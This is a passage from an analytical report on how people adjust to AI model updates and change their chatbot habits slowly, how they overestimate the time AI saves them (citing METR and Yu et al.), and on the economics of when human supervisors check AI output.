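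GPT-5 also made ChatGPT less predictable. It used a *router* that sent each question to either a faster model or one that reasoned at greater length (SiliconANGLE, 2025). In *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, Goldman (2025) said the router triggered the complaints. A router makes it harder to learn what an AI can do, because someone who gets a poor answer may not know whether the stronger model would also have failed.

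OpenAI reversed its decision within a day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 8 August to bring GPT-4o back for ChatGPT Plus subscribers, and on 12 August he said it was available to all paying users by default. Altman admitted that OpenAI had underestimated how much people valued some of GPT-4o's qualities, "even if GPT-5 performs better in most ways" (Thurrott, *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*). Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, called the failure to keep offering GPT-4o "a miss" (Heath, 2025, *ChatGPT won’t remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash*).

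Altman also promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, which gave most users 15 days' notice. Business and education customers could use it in customized chatbots until 3 April.

OpenAI argued that newer models were warmer and easier to customize, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. This figure probably understates how many people preferred it. Users quoted in ABP Live's *OpenAI May Kill ChatGPT-4o For Good, & Users Are Furious About It* pointed out that GPT-4o was no longer the default and that people had to pay for it. According to ABP Live, Altman also admitted that GPT-5.2 wrote less well because OpenAI had concentrated on coding, reasoning and mathematics. Some users who complained that a newer model was worse for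 their purposes may therefore have been right.

GPT-4o remained in the API for longer. OpenAI scheduled the earliest version for removal on 23 October 2026, according to Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026). The same website's *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) gives 14 January 2027 as the date GPT-4o will leave the API altogether. In October 2026, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) that supporters were still asking OpenAI to release the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that others could keep it running.

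### Stability against improvement

Keeping an old model available lets people continue to use what they have learned about it, but it also keeps the model's faults in use. Willison quotes an OpenAI statement that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Some of the people most attached to the model may have been those it served worst, although losing it suddenly could also have harmed them.

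People's beliefs about AI can also fall out of date when they keep using an old model. Before GPT-5, many users stayed with GPT-4o because it was the default, and Willison notes that they missed a year of advances. Moving everyone to a new model at least exposes them to its abilities, even if they don't explore them.

Whether an update is worth the disruption depends partly on how long people have to benefit from it. The user whose results fell from 100 to 92 might need 100 cases to learn the new pattern, and each mistake might set her back by as much work as doing ten cases by hand. She would make eight mistakes while relearning and lose the equivalent of 80 cases of work. Afterwards she would save five cases of work in every hundred, so she would need another 1,600 cases to make up the loss. At ten cases a day, that would take more than five months, and another incompatible update may arrive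 before then.

The update would be a net benefit if the new model were much better, if mistakes did little harm, or if the user had been unable to do the other 20 cases herself. It would also help if the developer kept both versions available for a while, because she could use the old one for urgent work while she learned where the new one fails. Running two models costs the developer more, but the overlap would let many users benefit from the improvement without relearning the system through their mistakes.

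## Why people use new models in old ways

Some users may lose out after an update because they do not know their AI has changed, but many know they have a new model and still ask it for the same things they asked the old one. Researchers can use chat logs to measure how much individuals change their use of AI over months, but not to see why. Someone who never asks a chatbot to analyse a spreadsheet may think it can't, may not have a spreadsheet, or may prefer to do the analysis herself.

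### How little individual users change

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed 11,905 people who used Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. They left out anyone who had used it in the previous three months, so that they could study people from when they started. They sampled about 250 people for each number of active days, from one day up to 50 or more, because an ordinary random sample would have contained few heavy users.

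The researchers divided each person's active days into quarters and compared the first with the last. Sentence length, their measure of how complex users' messages were, rose by 6 to 10%. The share of conversations in which users completed a task rose by at most 2%. Over the same six months, Copilot's users as a group changed about three times as much as individual users did, and the differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large as the individual changes.

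Simple factual look-ups fell from 62.4% of the group's tasks to 49.2%, while requests to write something rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. These changes alone don't show that people were learning to do more with AI, because the group's membership was also changing. Suppose 100 people consistently make complex requests 10% of the time, and 100 newcomers join who make them 30% of the time. If everyone is equally active, the share of complex requests doubles to 20%, even though no one has changed how they use AI.

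Hicke and Tomlinson looked at people who were active on Copilot for only one to four days, and so had little time to learn, and grouped them by when they first used it. Those who joined later already behaved differently from those who joined earlier, in line with the overall trend. Heavy users also differed from light users in their first conversations, before practice could have had much effect.

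People used Copilot for roughly 10 to 30% fewer different purposes and subjects in the last quarter of their active days than in the first. Exploring less makes sense for someone who has found what she needs, but it also makes her less likely to discover what the next model does better.

Hicke and Tomlinson acknowledge that averages can hide change. If half the users began writing longer messages and half shorter ones, the average would barely move. Their measure of completed tasks is also weak. The AI that sorted the conversations mostly marked them as incomplete when the user had no particular task, such as when someone only typed "Hi". They also did not examine how people responded to particular model updates, so their results show that people change little with practice, but not whether they ignore improvements.

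### Phrasing settles within a few conversations

*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) examined conversations that 7,955 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024, taken from the public WildChat collection. The study separated what each person asked for from the wording around it. In "can you help me write a cover letter", for example, "write a cover letter" is the request and "can you help me" is the wording around it.

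They converted each part into a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A request or a wording counted as a new type if its numbers were far enough from those of everything the person had written before. For the 2,032 most persistent users, the average number of types after *i* conversations closely fitted these formulas:

types of request ≈ 0.645*i* + 0.898

types of wording ≈ 1.004 ln(*i* + 0.768) + 0.450

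| Conversations | Types of request | Types of wording |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 7.3 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 13.8 | 3.5 |

People kept bringing new requests but came up with most of their wordings in their first few conversations. Each person's neighbouring conversations also grew more similar over time. This trend disappeared when Zhu and colleagues shuffled the order of each person's conversations, so it was not a by-product of having more conversations to compare. Users did not grow more similar to one another, which suggests that they were not all discovering the wording that works best.

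The steady supply of new requests is compatible with the Copilot users' shrinking range because the two studies counted different things. Hicke and Tomlinson sorted conversations into nine broad purposes and thirty subjects. Someone who asks for a birthday poem and later for a limerick about the office printer has made two different requests with the same purpose.

People's early wording predicts their later wording. Those who wrote "please" in their first five conversations used it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. Zhu and colleagues suggest that early attempts shape later habits. They tried to rule out differences in politeness by fitting a regression that allows each user a personal tendency to use the word. But whether someone wrote "please" early on is a fixed fact about that person, so the regression can't distinguish a habit formed in those five conversations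 from existing politeness. The researchers accept that their data cannot establish causes.

Zhu and colleagues compared the conversations of 246 people before and after they moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The wording of these users' first GPT-4 conversations differed more from their last GPT-3.5 conversations than those last conversations differed from one another. The researchers interpret this as a return to exploration, but someone who replaced one fixed phrase with another would produce the same result without exploring. Conversations further apart in time may also differ more regardless of the model, and the researchers did not compare these users with people who stayed on GPT-3.5.

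These users had also chosen GPT-4 themselves, on a separate page, so they knew they were trying something new. People whose chatbot changes but keeps its name don't have that reason to experiment.

WildChat's users are unusual too. They got free access through Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in return for making their conversations public. Hicke and Tomlinson found that WildChat users most resembled the heaviest Copilot users. Even among people who used WildChat on only a few days, 14.5% of conversations were about programming, compared with 5.1% among similar Copilot users. Researchers can identify WildChat users only by internet address, so a family that shares a connection may count as one person.

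Both sets of logs come from a time when using AI mostly meant typing into a chat box. They are good evidence that habits form early, but weaker evidence of what people do today when offered an agent that can work alone for hours.

### Whether experienced users have learned

More recent data from Claude looks more hopeful. *Learning curves*, a report by Maxim Massenkoff and colleagues (Anthropic, 2026), examined a week of conversations from February 2026. People who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely than newer users to have a conversation that Claude judged successful. The gap was about 3 points when the researchers compared people doing the same narrow task, and about 4 points when they also controlled for the model, the purpose of the conversation and the user's country.

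Longer-standing users were therefore not just bringing easier tasks. But the comparison is between different people in the same week, so a lead of this size could appear without any learning. Suppose that half of the people who sign up succeed 80% of the time and the other half 60%, so newcomers average 70%. If 90% of the first group and 40% of the second are still using Claude six months later, the remaining users will average almost 74%, even though none of them has improved.

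Anthropic acknowledges this possibility and says early adopters may also have been more technical to begin with. The Copilot results make both explanations more plausible, since heavy Copilot users stood out from the start and individual users hardly improved. Learning could still account for part of the lead, but Anthropic would have to follow the same people from the day they signed up to find out how much.

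Even a real improvement might only mean that people had learned to write clearer requests, which helps with any model, rather than that they had noticed what the newest one can do. A better test would be to measure long-standing users' lead over new users just before and just after a major release. If old habits hold long-standing users back, their lead should shrink after the release.

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) tracked individual users and reports that, six months after joining, they were sending 50% more messages a day than at first and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds because it counts every kind of task a person has ever tried, out of 53, and so can never fall. Someone who tried four kinds in her first month would double her total by trying four more, once each, over the next five months. The growth in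 messages is harder to dismiss, but people can send more messages without using ChatGPT for anything new.

### Capability overhang

OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) presents light use of AI as an economic problem for whole countries. OpenAI measured use by counting *reasoning tokens*, the pieces of text a model generates while it works out an answer. Among people on the $20-a-month ChatGPT Plus plan, a "power user" at the 95th percentile used 7 times as many reasoning tokens as the median user, and almost 3 times as many per message. The average OpenAI employee used 15 times as many as the typical Plus user.

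OpenAI also looked at ChatGPT Enterprise, its product for large organizations. Among people who used it at least once a month, 19% had never used its data analysis, 14% had never used a reasoning model and 12% had never used search.

These figures compare users with one another, but OpenAI defines the overhang as the gap between typical use and what the tools can do. If a new model can do twice as much as the last one and nobody changes how they use it, the overhang grows, but the power user still uses 7 times as many tokens as the typical user. If power users then halve their use, the ratio falls to 3.5, although the typical user gets no more out of AI than before. In a footnote, OpenAI calls its measure an imperfect proxy because it does not capture the upper limit of what AI tools can do.

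The number of reasoning tokens people use also depends on what they need. A gardener who asks when to prune roses uses few because the question is easy. The Enterprise figures have a similar weakness. They imply that 81% of active users had tried data analysis, and some of the others may not work with data.

OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026), an essay from the same month, defines the overhang more broadly, as the gap between what AI can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from it. It cites the same sevenfold difference. But tokens measure how much computing a person uses, and a person can use a lot on work of little value.

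OpenAI benefits if people believe they should use AI more. Its report on the overhang also promotes OpenAI for Countries, a programme of partnerships with governments, and the essay argues that every person, business and country needs access to computing power. This interest does not make the figures wrong, but it gives OpenAI a reason to describe low use as a failure to keep up, when people might not find the product useful enough to use more.

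### The case against the product

In *How will OpenAI compete?*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans argues that talk of a capability gap is a way to avoid admitting that ChatGPT lacks clear *product-market fit*, meaning that it does not yet meet a need well enough for most people to make it a habit. He points out that only 5% of its users pay and that 80% sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or fewer than three a day on average.

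The purpose of a map or a calendar is obvious, but a chatbot gives people an empty box and leaves them to think of a use for it. Evans argues that a better model behind the same box may not help someone who cannot think what to type. He expects many of the most useful applications to come from products that other companies build on the models. On this view, the problem is that OpenAI is asking users to do a product designer's work, not that they are slow to learn.

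Evans overstates how lightly people use ChatGPT. His figure, that 80% of users sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, does not support his suggestion that they use it a couple of times a week at most. Someone who sent just under 1,000 messages over the year averaged about 19 a week. Many people also joined during the year, and someone who signed up in October and sent 900 messages by the end of December averaged about ten a day but would still be counted in the 80%.

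Data on how people use Claude in different products give his main argument some support. In a June report, Anthropic (2026) found that the median chat conversation that produced a blog post or article went through 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, a product for handing over whole tasks, the median session that produced a post or article had one human prompt. Users also left more decisions to Claude in Claude Code than in chat when both products used the same class of model. Product design therefore seems to affect how people use a model, although people who choose Claude Code may already be more willing to delegate.

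Some people limit their use of AI on purpose. For *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 graduate students in 2025, 35 of whom used AI. After it failed them, they checked its work more carefully, changed their prompts or stopped giving it certain tasks. They also worried about losing skills and about what colleagues would think. Someone reading a chat log can't tell whether a person chose to limit their use of AI or didn't know what it could do.

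People may set sensible limits on what they ask AI models to do, then keep those limits after the models improve. For example, someone who gave up on asking chatbots to check contracts may not try again with a newer model.

### Signs that habits can change quickly

Figures from 2026 show much faster change than the older logs. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other work. The number of people who used it each week grew more than fivefold in the first half of the year. How far people had moved from ChatGPT to Codex by June depended heavily on where they worked:

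| Users of ChatGPT or Codex | Share who used Codex | Codex's share of the text that both generated |
|---|---|---|
| People with personal accounts | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| People with accounts through an organization | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI employees | Almost all | 99.8% |

Johnston and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, argue that if adoption depended only on a model's abilities, people would use it similarly wherever it was available. They attribute the differences in use to circumstances such as access to the right files, workers' skills, managers' expectations and ways of reviewing the AI's work. This supports Evans more than it supports the idea that users are slow, although the groups also differ in what they need. OpenAI's employees work with software, know AI well and can use as much of it as they like.

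At OpenAI, the median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as much text with Codex and ChatGPT in June 2026 as in November 2025. Agents produce a lot of text as they work, so this does not mean 13 times as much legal work. But it does suggest that people outside engineering can change how they use AI within months when their surroundings encourage it.

Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, found that the amount of text ChatGPT Enterprise generated rose about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among organizations that already had it in June 2025, the increase was nearly fourfold. Use accelerated in early 2026 at about the same time in all the organizations, whether they had adopted it recently or long before. If employees had caused the acceleration by gradually learning to use it, it should have come sooner in the organizations that started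 earlier. A change that reached everyone at once, such as a better model or new features, fits the timing better.

Programmers have moved quickly too. *Agentic Much?* (2026) estimates that adoption of coding agents on the code-sharing site GitHub had reached between 22% and 29% by February 2026. Adoption was spread across many kinds of project, and the study attributes it partly to stronger models.

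A new ability can also attract ordinary users when its results are easy to see. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) links the growth of multimedia use to the release of a new image model in April. Multimedia use reached 7.8% of ChatGPT messages, but its share had been rising since the start of the year, so the new model was not the only cause.

Most of these figures describe groups, so they have the weakness that Hicke and Tomlinson exposed. For example, the share of personal Codex users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose almost tenfold in the first half of 2026. Some users may have become more ambitious as the agent improved. But Codex also gained many users in that time, and the new users may have started with bigger tasks.

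### What would settle the dispute

To separate the explanations, researchers would have to look at the tasks people do not give to AI and ask why. Imagine a worker who does 100 tasks in a month. Tests show that a current model could do 40 of them well enough, but she gives it only 10. The other 30 are her capability overhang, and she might have several reasons for keeping them:

| Why she does the task herself | Tasks |
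|---|---|
| She does not think the AI can do it | 12 |
| She knows it can, but explaining the task and checking the result would take longer | 10 |
| Her employer does not allow her to share the files | 5 |
| She enjoys the task or wants to stay in practice | 3 |

Lag could explain only the first 12, and only if her belief was true of an earlier model. A better product could reduce the next 10, for example by drawing on files she already has open. Her employer could change the rule that accounts for five more. The last three are not a problem. OpenAI's token counts could be the same whether all 30 of a worker's tasks belonged in the first row or the last.

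An experiment could then test the causes by randomly assigning workers to three groups. Researchers could show the first group what a current model can do with tasks from their own jobs, but leave them with the ordinary chat box. They could give the second group the same model inside software they already use, without any explanation, and give the third group neither. If the examples led to lasting new uses, then workers had been held back by not knowing what the model could do. If only the built-in model did, Evans would be closer to the truth. If neither did, many people may have been right that AI was not worth the trouble for their work.

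The experiment should measure the quality of the work and the time it takes, since counting messages or tokens would make any increase in use look like a success. The researchers would need to time the work themselves, because people often misjudge how much time AI saves them.

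## How people misjudge the time AI saves them

People decide whether to use AI partly by how much time they expect it to save, and experience does little to correct that expectation. Someone who writes a report with a chatbot in two hours doesn't find out how long it would have taken without one. If she wrote it again without the chatbot, the work would be easier because she had already done it once. Researchers avoid this problem by comparing different people doing the same tasks with and without AI, or by randomly choosing which tasks a person may use AI for.

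Several of these experiments have found that people expect AI to save more time than it does, whereas a lag in understanding would lead them to underestimate the time saved.

### Predicted and measured times

In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 401 US adults to predict how long 24 small tasks would take alone and with help from either an AI or a highly intelligent person. The tasks included naming an Olympic medallist, explaining how to boil an egg and summarizing an article. Another 836 people did the tasks, either alone or with GPT-4o in a chat window on the same page. A hidden timer recorded how long they took, and the researchers discarded wrong or careless answers.

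On average, people expected AI to save 68 seconds a task and the intelligent person to save 17. Their predictions for working alone were within 3 seconds of the measured average, but tasks done with AI took 58 seconds longer than predicted. AI saved 26 seconds on the harder tasks and made no significant difference on the easy ones. Yu and colleagues call this overestimate of the time AI saves the *speedup illusion*.

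People's predictions for working alone were accurate partly because their errors cancelled out. They underestimated the time for information-processing tasks by 29 seconds and overestimated the time for writing tasks by 24 seconds. The study compares averages, so it can't show how well any one person predicts.

In one of the most striking errors, people expected AI to save them more than two minutes on a logic problem, but it slowed them down by almost two. GPT-4o tended to give long, technical answers to this problem, and one participant had to ask it for a simpler version.

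The same team obtained similar results in a larger study, reported in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). This time 600 people made predictions and 1,001 did the tasks. They rated effort on a scale from 1 to 7:

| | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Time alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| Time with AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Time saved by AI | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
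| Effort alone | 2.66 | 2.36 |
| Effort with AI | 1.76 | 1.74 |

The measured saving of 7.5 seconds was not statistically significant. On the easy tasks, such as adding 27 and 56, AI made people 10 seconds slower. Typing a sum like that into a chatbot takes longer than working it out.

The two papers appear to describe separate studies, because the sample sizes and demographics differ and the researchers changed some of the tasks. But both studies recruited through the survey platform Prolific, so their participants may overlap. The second study is best treated as the same team repeating its own result, which is weaker support than a replication by someone else.

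GPT-4o is an old model, but a better one would probably not save much more time on the easy tasks. In the first study, GPT-4o took less than three seconds to reply, so people spent nearly all the time reading, thinking and typing. A newer model might help by giving clearer answers, for example on the logic problem. Both studies used tasks that take less than five minutes, so their results may not apply to work that takes an afternoon.

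### Using AI for easy tasks

*The efficiency-gain illusion* also compares how often people say they would use AI with how often they do. The researchers gave 498 people four tasks each and put an optional chatbot below the answer box. People used it for 47% of tasks, while those in the prediction sample had said they would use AI for 33%. The gap was wider on easy tasks (38% actual use against 20% predicted) than on difficult ones (57% against 46%).

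More than half of people (54%) used the chatbot to find another word for "enjoy", although almost no one had said they would. The size of this gap is uncertain, because a table in the same paper lists it as 32 points, which would mean about a fifth had said they would use AI.

Yu and colleagues conclude that people do not realize how much they use AI. But they asked one group how they would "prefer" to work, not what they would do, and had a different group do these tasks. Someone who would rather think of a synonym herself might still use a chatbot that is right below the answer box. The researchers also counted a single prompt as using AI, even if the person only wanted to check an answer.

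The paper describes much of this use as inefficient, since people who chose AI were no faster and reported slightly more effort. But people may have been more likely to use the chatbot when they found a task hard, which could explain the extra effort. When the researchers decided at random who would use AI, it reduced effort from 2.36 to 1.74. Spending ten extra seconds on a task can be sensible if it makes the task easier.

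A third experiment, with 592 people, tested whether using AI corrects the illusion. People who had to use AI for two tasks then chose it for 44.5% of the easy tasks that followed, compared with 27.7% for people who had done the first two alone. They also agreed less strongly that the easy tasks were faster to do alone, but only by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale, and people generally agreed that working alone was faster. The researchers asked this after people had chosen whether to use AI, so some may have been justifying their choice. The experiment was also too short to show whether choosing AI more often becomes a habit.

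### METR's trials with software developers

The best-known evidence that people misjudge the time AI saves comes from a trial by METR, the organisation that measures AI time horizons. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. When they used AI, they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

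The table converts the results to a task that would take 100 minutes without AI:

| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 61 |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 62 |
| Forecast by the developers | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The developers thought AI had saved them 20% of their time when it had made them 19% slower. The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so its size is uncertain, but even at the low end they were wrong to think AI had sped them up.

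The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, so they misjudged the AI rather than the work. They had even recorded the times themselves, but every task was different, so a developer who was slow with AI could easily have concluded that the task was hard.

Becker and colleagues found evidence that the slowdown came partly from the setting. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the developers already knew them well, which left less for AI to contribute. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The researchers said AI might speed up people starting a new project or working on unfamiliar code.

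These results are now mainly of historical interest, because AI coding tools have improved so much since then. METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time (confidence interval −38% to +9%) and the new ones 4% less (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include the possibility that AI made no difference.

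METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged people from joining. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

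Withholding tasks could make a trial understate how much time AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand, and AI halves the time for five of them but doesn't help with the rest. It would save her 25 of 100 hours. If she withholds three of the tasks that AI speeds up from the trial, the researchers will see a saving of only 10 hours in 70, or 14%.

METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, though its trial can't show by how much. Other methods suggest large gains but depend on strong assumptions. METR (2026) had an AI read records of 5,305 sessions in which seven of its staff used Claude Code, and estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. The estimates imply that the staff did these tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast with Claude Code, but METR treats these figures as a rough upper limit. Kwa (2026) uses the amount of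 code Anthropic produces to calculate that AI agents have more than doubled its researchers' output. This assumes that the code is as good and as concise as before, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

The 2025 trial is still good evidence that experienced people can be wrong about whether AI is saving them time, but it is not a reason to think that current AI slows programmers down. Such mistakes matter most when the real saving is close to zero. If an agent can do a day's programming while its user spends an hour on it, she is right to use it even if she thinks she spent only half an hour.

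### Less effort and uncounted time

People may overestimate the time AI saves because they mistake an easier task for a quicker one. In both studies by Yu and colleagues, AI reduced effort by about 0.6 points on the seven-point scale but had little effect on time. People who disliked thinking hard also expected AI to save more time. A developer in METR's 2025 trial similarly said he found using AI much more enjoyable than the gruelling alternative, as quoted in IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？*.

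This evidence is suggestive, but none of the experiments varied effort while keeping time the same. In the third experiment in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, using AI changed people's beliefs about time but had no significant effect on their beliefs about effort. METR researcher Nate Rush told IBM that the 2025 trial could not yet explain why the developers' impressions were so wrong.

People may also forget to count the time they spend writing prompts and checking answers. In the larger study by Yu and colleagues, people who used AI spent an average of 48.7 seconds on prompting and 37.6 seconds on dealing with the reply. They had expected the whole task to take 43.3 seconds, less than the prompting alone. (The two parts add up to the full time, so "prompting" presumably includes reading the task.)

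METR's screen recordings show that developers with AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more prompting, waiting, reviewing the AI's work and doing nothing visible. But reviewing took only 9% of their time and waiting 4%. If developers forgot both on a task that took 119 minutes, they would still remember about 104 minutes, well above the 80 they reported. They must have overlooked something else, such as the time spent prompting, or overestimated how long the work would have taken without AI.

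The Los Angeles Times' *AI is cutting hours of office work* (2026) describes a survey of 6,000 workers who said AI saved them about 11 hours a week. They also said they spent more than six hours a week checking its output, fixing mistakes and rerunning prompts. If they hadn't already subtracted this time, AI really saved them less than five hours a week. The survey came from an institute sponsored by Glean, which sells workplace AI. Since the workers could report the extra work, they may have noticed it without counting it against the time AI saved them.

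### Surveys of time saved

Surveys that ask workers how much time AI saves them contain these errors, and a larger sample doesn't remove them. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues surveyed 38,375 US adults for *AI and Time at Work* (2026). Nine percent of workers said AI saved them at least eight hours a week, and they accounted for more than half of all the reported savings. If the people who report the biggest savings also exaggerate the most, the benefits are more evenly spread than the survey suggests.

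There is some evidence of such exaggeration. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) looked closely at seven who credited AI with multiplying the value of their work at least tenfold. METR could see the work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Respondents overall estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's trial was measuring a slowdown. The trial involved different people and tasks, so the two results don't strictly conflict.

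Even someone who measures her time perfectly can overstate the benefit of AI, because AI changes which tasks are worth doing. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who divides an eight-hour day equally between documents, which take an hour each, and changes to a program, which take five hours each. AI then cuts the time for each program change to one hour, and she still divides her day equally:

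| | Documents | Program changes | Hours needed without AI | Hours needed with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her old day's work | 4 | 0.8 | 8 | 4.8 |
| Her new day's work | 4 | 4 | 24 | 8 |

She can truthfully report that AI makes her three times as fast, because she now does in eight hours what would have taken her 24 without it. But she used to make only 0.8 program changes a day, and the extra ones may be worth less to her. METR assumes that the value of her work is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of program changes. By that measure, her day is worth 2.24 times as much. This may be one reason why the median estimates in METR's survey were three times for speed but only 1.4 to two times for value.

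These errors also affect judgments of how quickly AI is accelerating its own development. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026 and concluded that a survey of the company's staff provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because people find such questions hard to answer accurately. In a later METR investigation, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate.

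Only part of the difference between 12 and two is exaggeration, since making individuals more productive does not speed up a whole company by the same amount. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR gave the employees' estimates very little weight, partly because the employees had answered informal polls with little thought.

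## What mistaken beliefs do to human oversight

Someone who overestimates how much time AI saves her mostly wastes her own time. But if she supervises an AI, a mistaken belief about its reliability can also harm other people. Supervisors rarely have time to check everything, so they check the work they expect to contain mistakes. Errors they do not expect may therefore reach a patient or a customer.

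### When checking pays

Suppose an AI's output is right with probability *p*, an error that nobody catches costs *L*, and checking the output costs *c*. If a check always finds the error, it is worth making when

(1 − p) × L > c

If an uncaught error causes a loss of 100 and checking costs 10, checking is worthwhile whenever the AI is less than 90% reliable. A supervisor who believes it is 95% reliable expects to lose only 5 by not checking, so she skips the check. If the AI is actually 85% reliable, skipping the check saves her 10 but loses her 15 on average.

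A supervisor with the opposite belief, who thinks a 95% reliable AI is 85% reliable, uses 10 on a check to avoid an average loss of 5. Both mistakes waste 5 in this example, but an unnecessary check can never waste more than 10, while skipping a necessary one can waste up to 90 if the AI is always wrong. Supervisors whose beliefs lag behind an improving AI make unnecessary checks, which usually wastes less than skipping necessary ones.

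If an AI is much less reliable on some tasks than on others, its supervisor needs to know which tasks those are, as well as its average reliability. Suppose it is 99% reliable on 80 tasks and 79% reliable on another 20, which makes 95% overall, and that each error costs 100 and each check costs 10. A supervisor who knows only the average expects errors to cost 5 per task, which is less than the cost of checking, so she checks nothing. She can then expect 4.2 errors on the 20 harder tasks, which cost her 420, when checking all 20 would have cost 200.

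Real checks also miss some errors. If a check finds a fraction *q* of them, it is worth making when *q* × (1 − *p*) × *L* is greater than *c*. A supervisor who finds half the errors should therefore check only when the AI is less than 80% reliable. If she thinks she finds them all, she will spend 10 on checking an AI that is 85% reliable and prevent an average loss of only 7.5.

### When someone else bears the loss

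The rule assumes that the person who decides whether to check also pays for the errors. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, built a mathematical model without this assumption. A worker chooses the probability *d* of giving a task to an AI and the effort *s* she puts into checking the result. If she finds an error, she redoes the task herself. The task succeeds with probability

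(1 − d)p_w + d p_a + d(1 − p_a)φ(s)p_w

where p_w and p_a are the success rates of the worker and the AI, and φ(s) is the chance that she detects an error. The three terms cover the cases in which she does the task correctly herself, the AI does it correctly, and the AI fails but she notices and puts it right.

The worker weighs success against her own effort. Her employer gains more from success than she does, loses more from failure and cares less about her effort. Huang and colleagues prove that the worker's best choice is always to do the task by hand, delegate it without checking, or delegate it and check. Her payoff changes linearly with how often she delegates (*d*), so she does best by delegating always or never. A tiny change in her skill or in the AI can therefore switch her between the two.

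In their main example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 to the worker and 26 to her employer, who counts only 30% of the cost of her effort. Consider a worker who cannot spot the AI's errors, so that checking is useless to her. Delegating lowers the chance of success by ten percentage points, which costs her 1.4, so she delegates if doing the task herself would take more than 1.4 worth of effort. If she believes that the AI succeeds 70% of the time, that threshold falls to 0.7, and if she believes 60%, it rises to 2.1. These figures give the following choices:

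| Effort of doing the task by hand | Believes 60% | Believes 65% (correct) | Believes 70% | Employer's loss if she delegates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | By hand | By hand | Delegates | 2.3 |
| 2 | By hand | Delegates | Delegates | 2.0 |
| 3 | Delegates | Delegates | Delegates | 1.7 |

In the middle row, a worker with an accurate belief about the AI delegates because it benefits her, but this leaves her employer worse off. If she had underestimated the AI, her employer would have been protected.

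Huang and colleagues find that when workers overestimate the AI, results get worse across a wider range of skill levels. Underestimating it leads more people to work by hand. This reduces the harm but also the benefit, because workers who are good at checking would have done better with the AI's help.

Improving the AI can also leave the employer worse off. If the AI's true success rate rises from 65% to 70% and the worker in the first row knows this, she starts to delegate. Her employer then loses 1.0 compared with before, because the AI is still less reliable than she is. Qi and Wang's scaling paradox depended on a worker who overestimated the AI, but here everyone's beliefs are correct.

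Huang and colleagues used one clinician's records to show how researchers could fit the model to real data. The clinician diagnosed 38 cases both alone and with an AI, and was fully correct in 44.7% of them alone and 39.5% with the AI. The AI alone scored 36.8%. Working with the AI took the clinician about a third less time. Under the model, these results mean the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors. But the difference between 39.5% and 36.8% is a single case, so the 9% figure is only an illustration.

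### Automation bias

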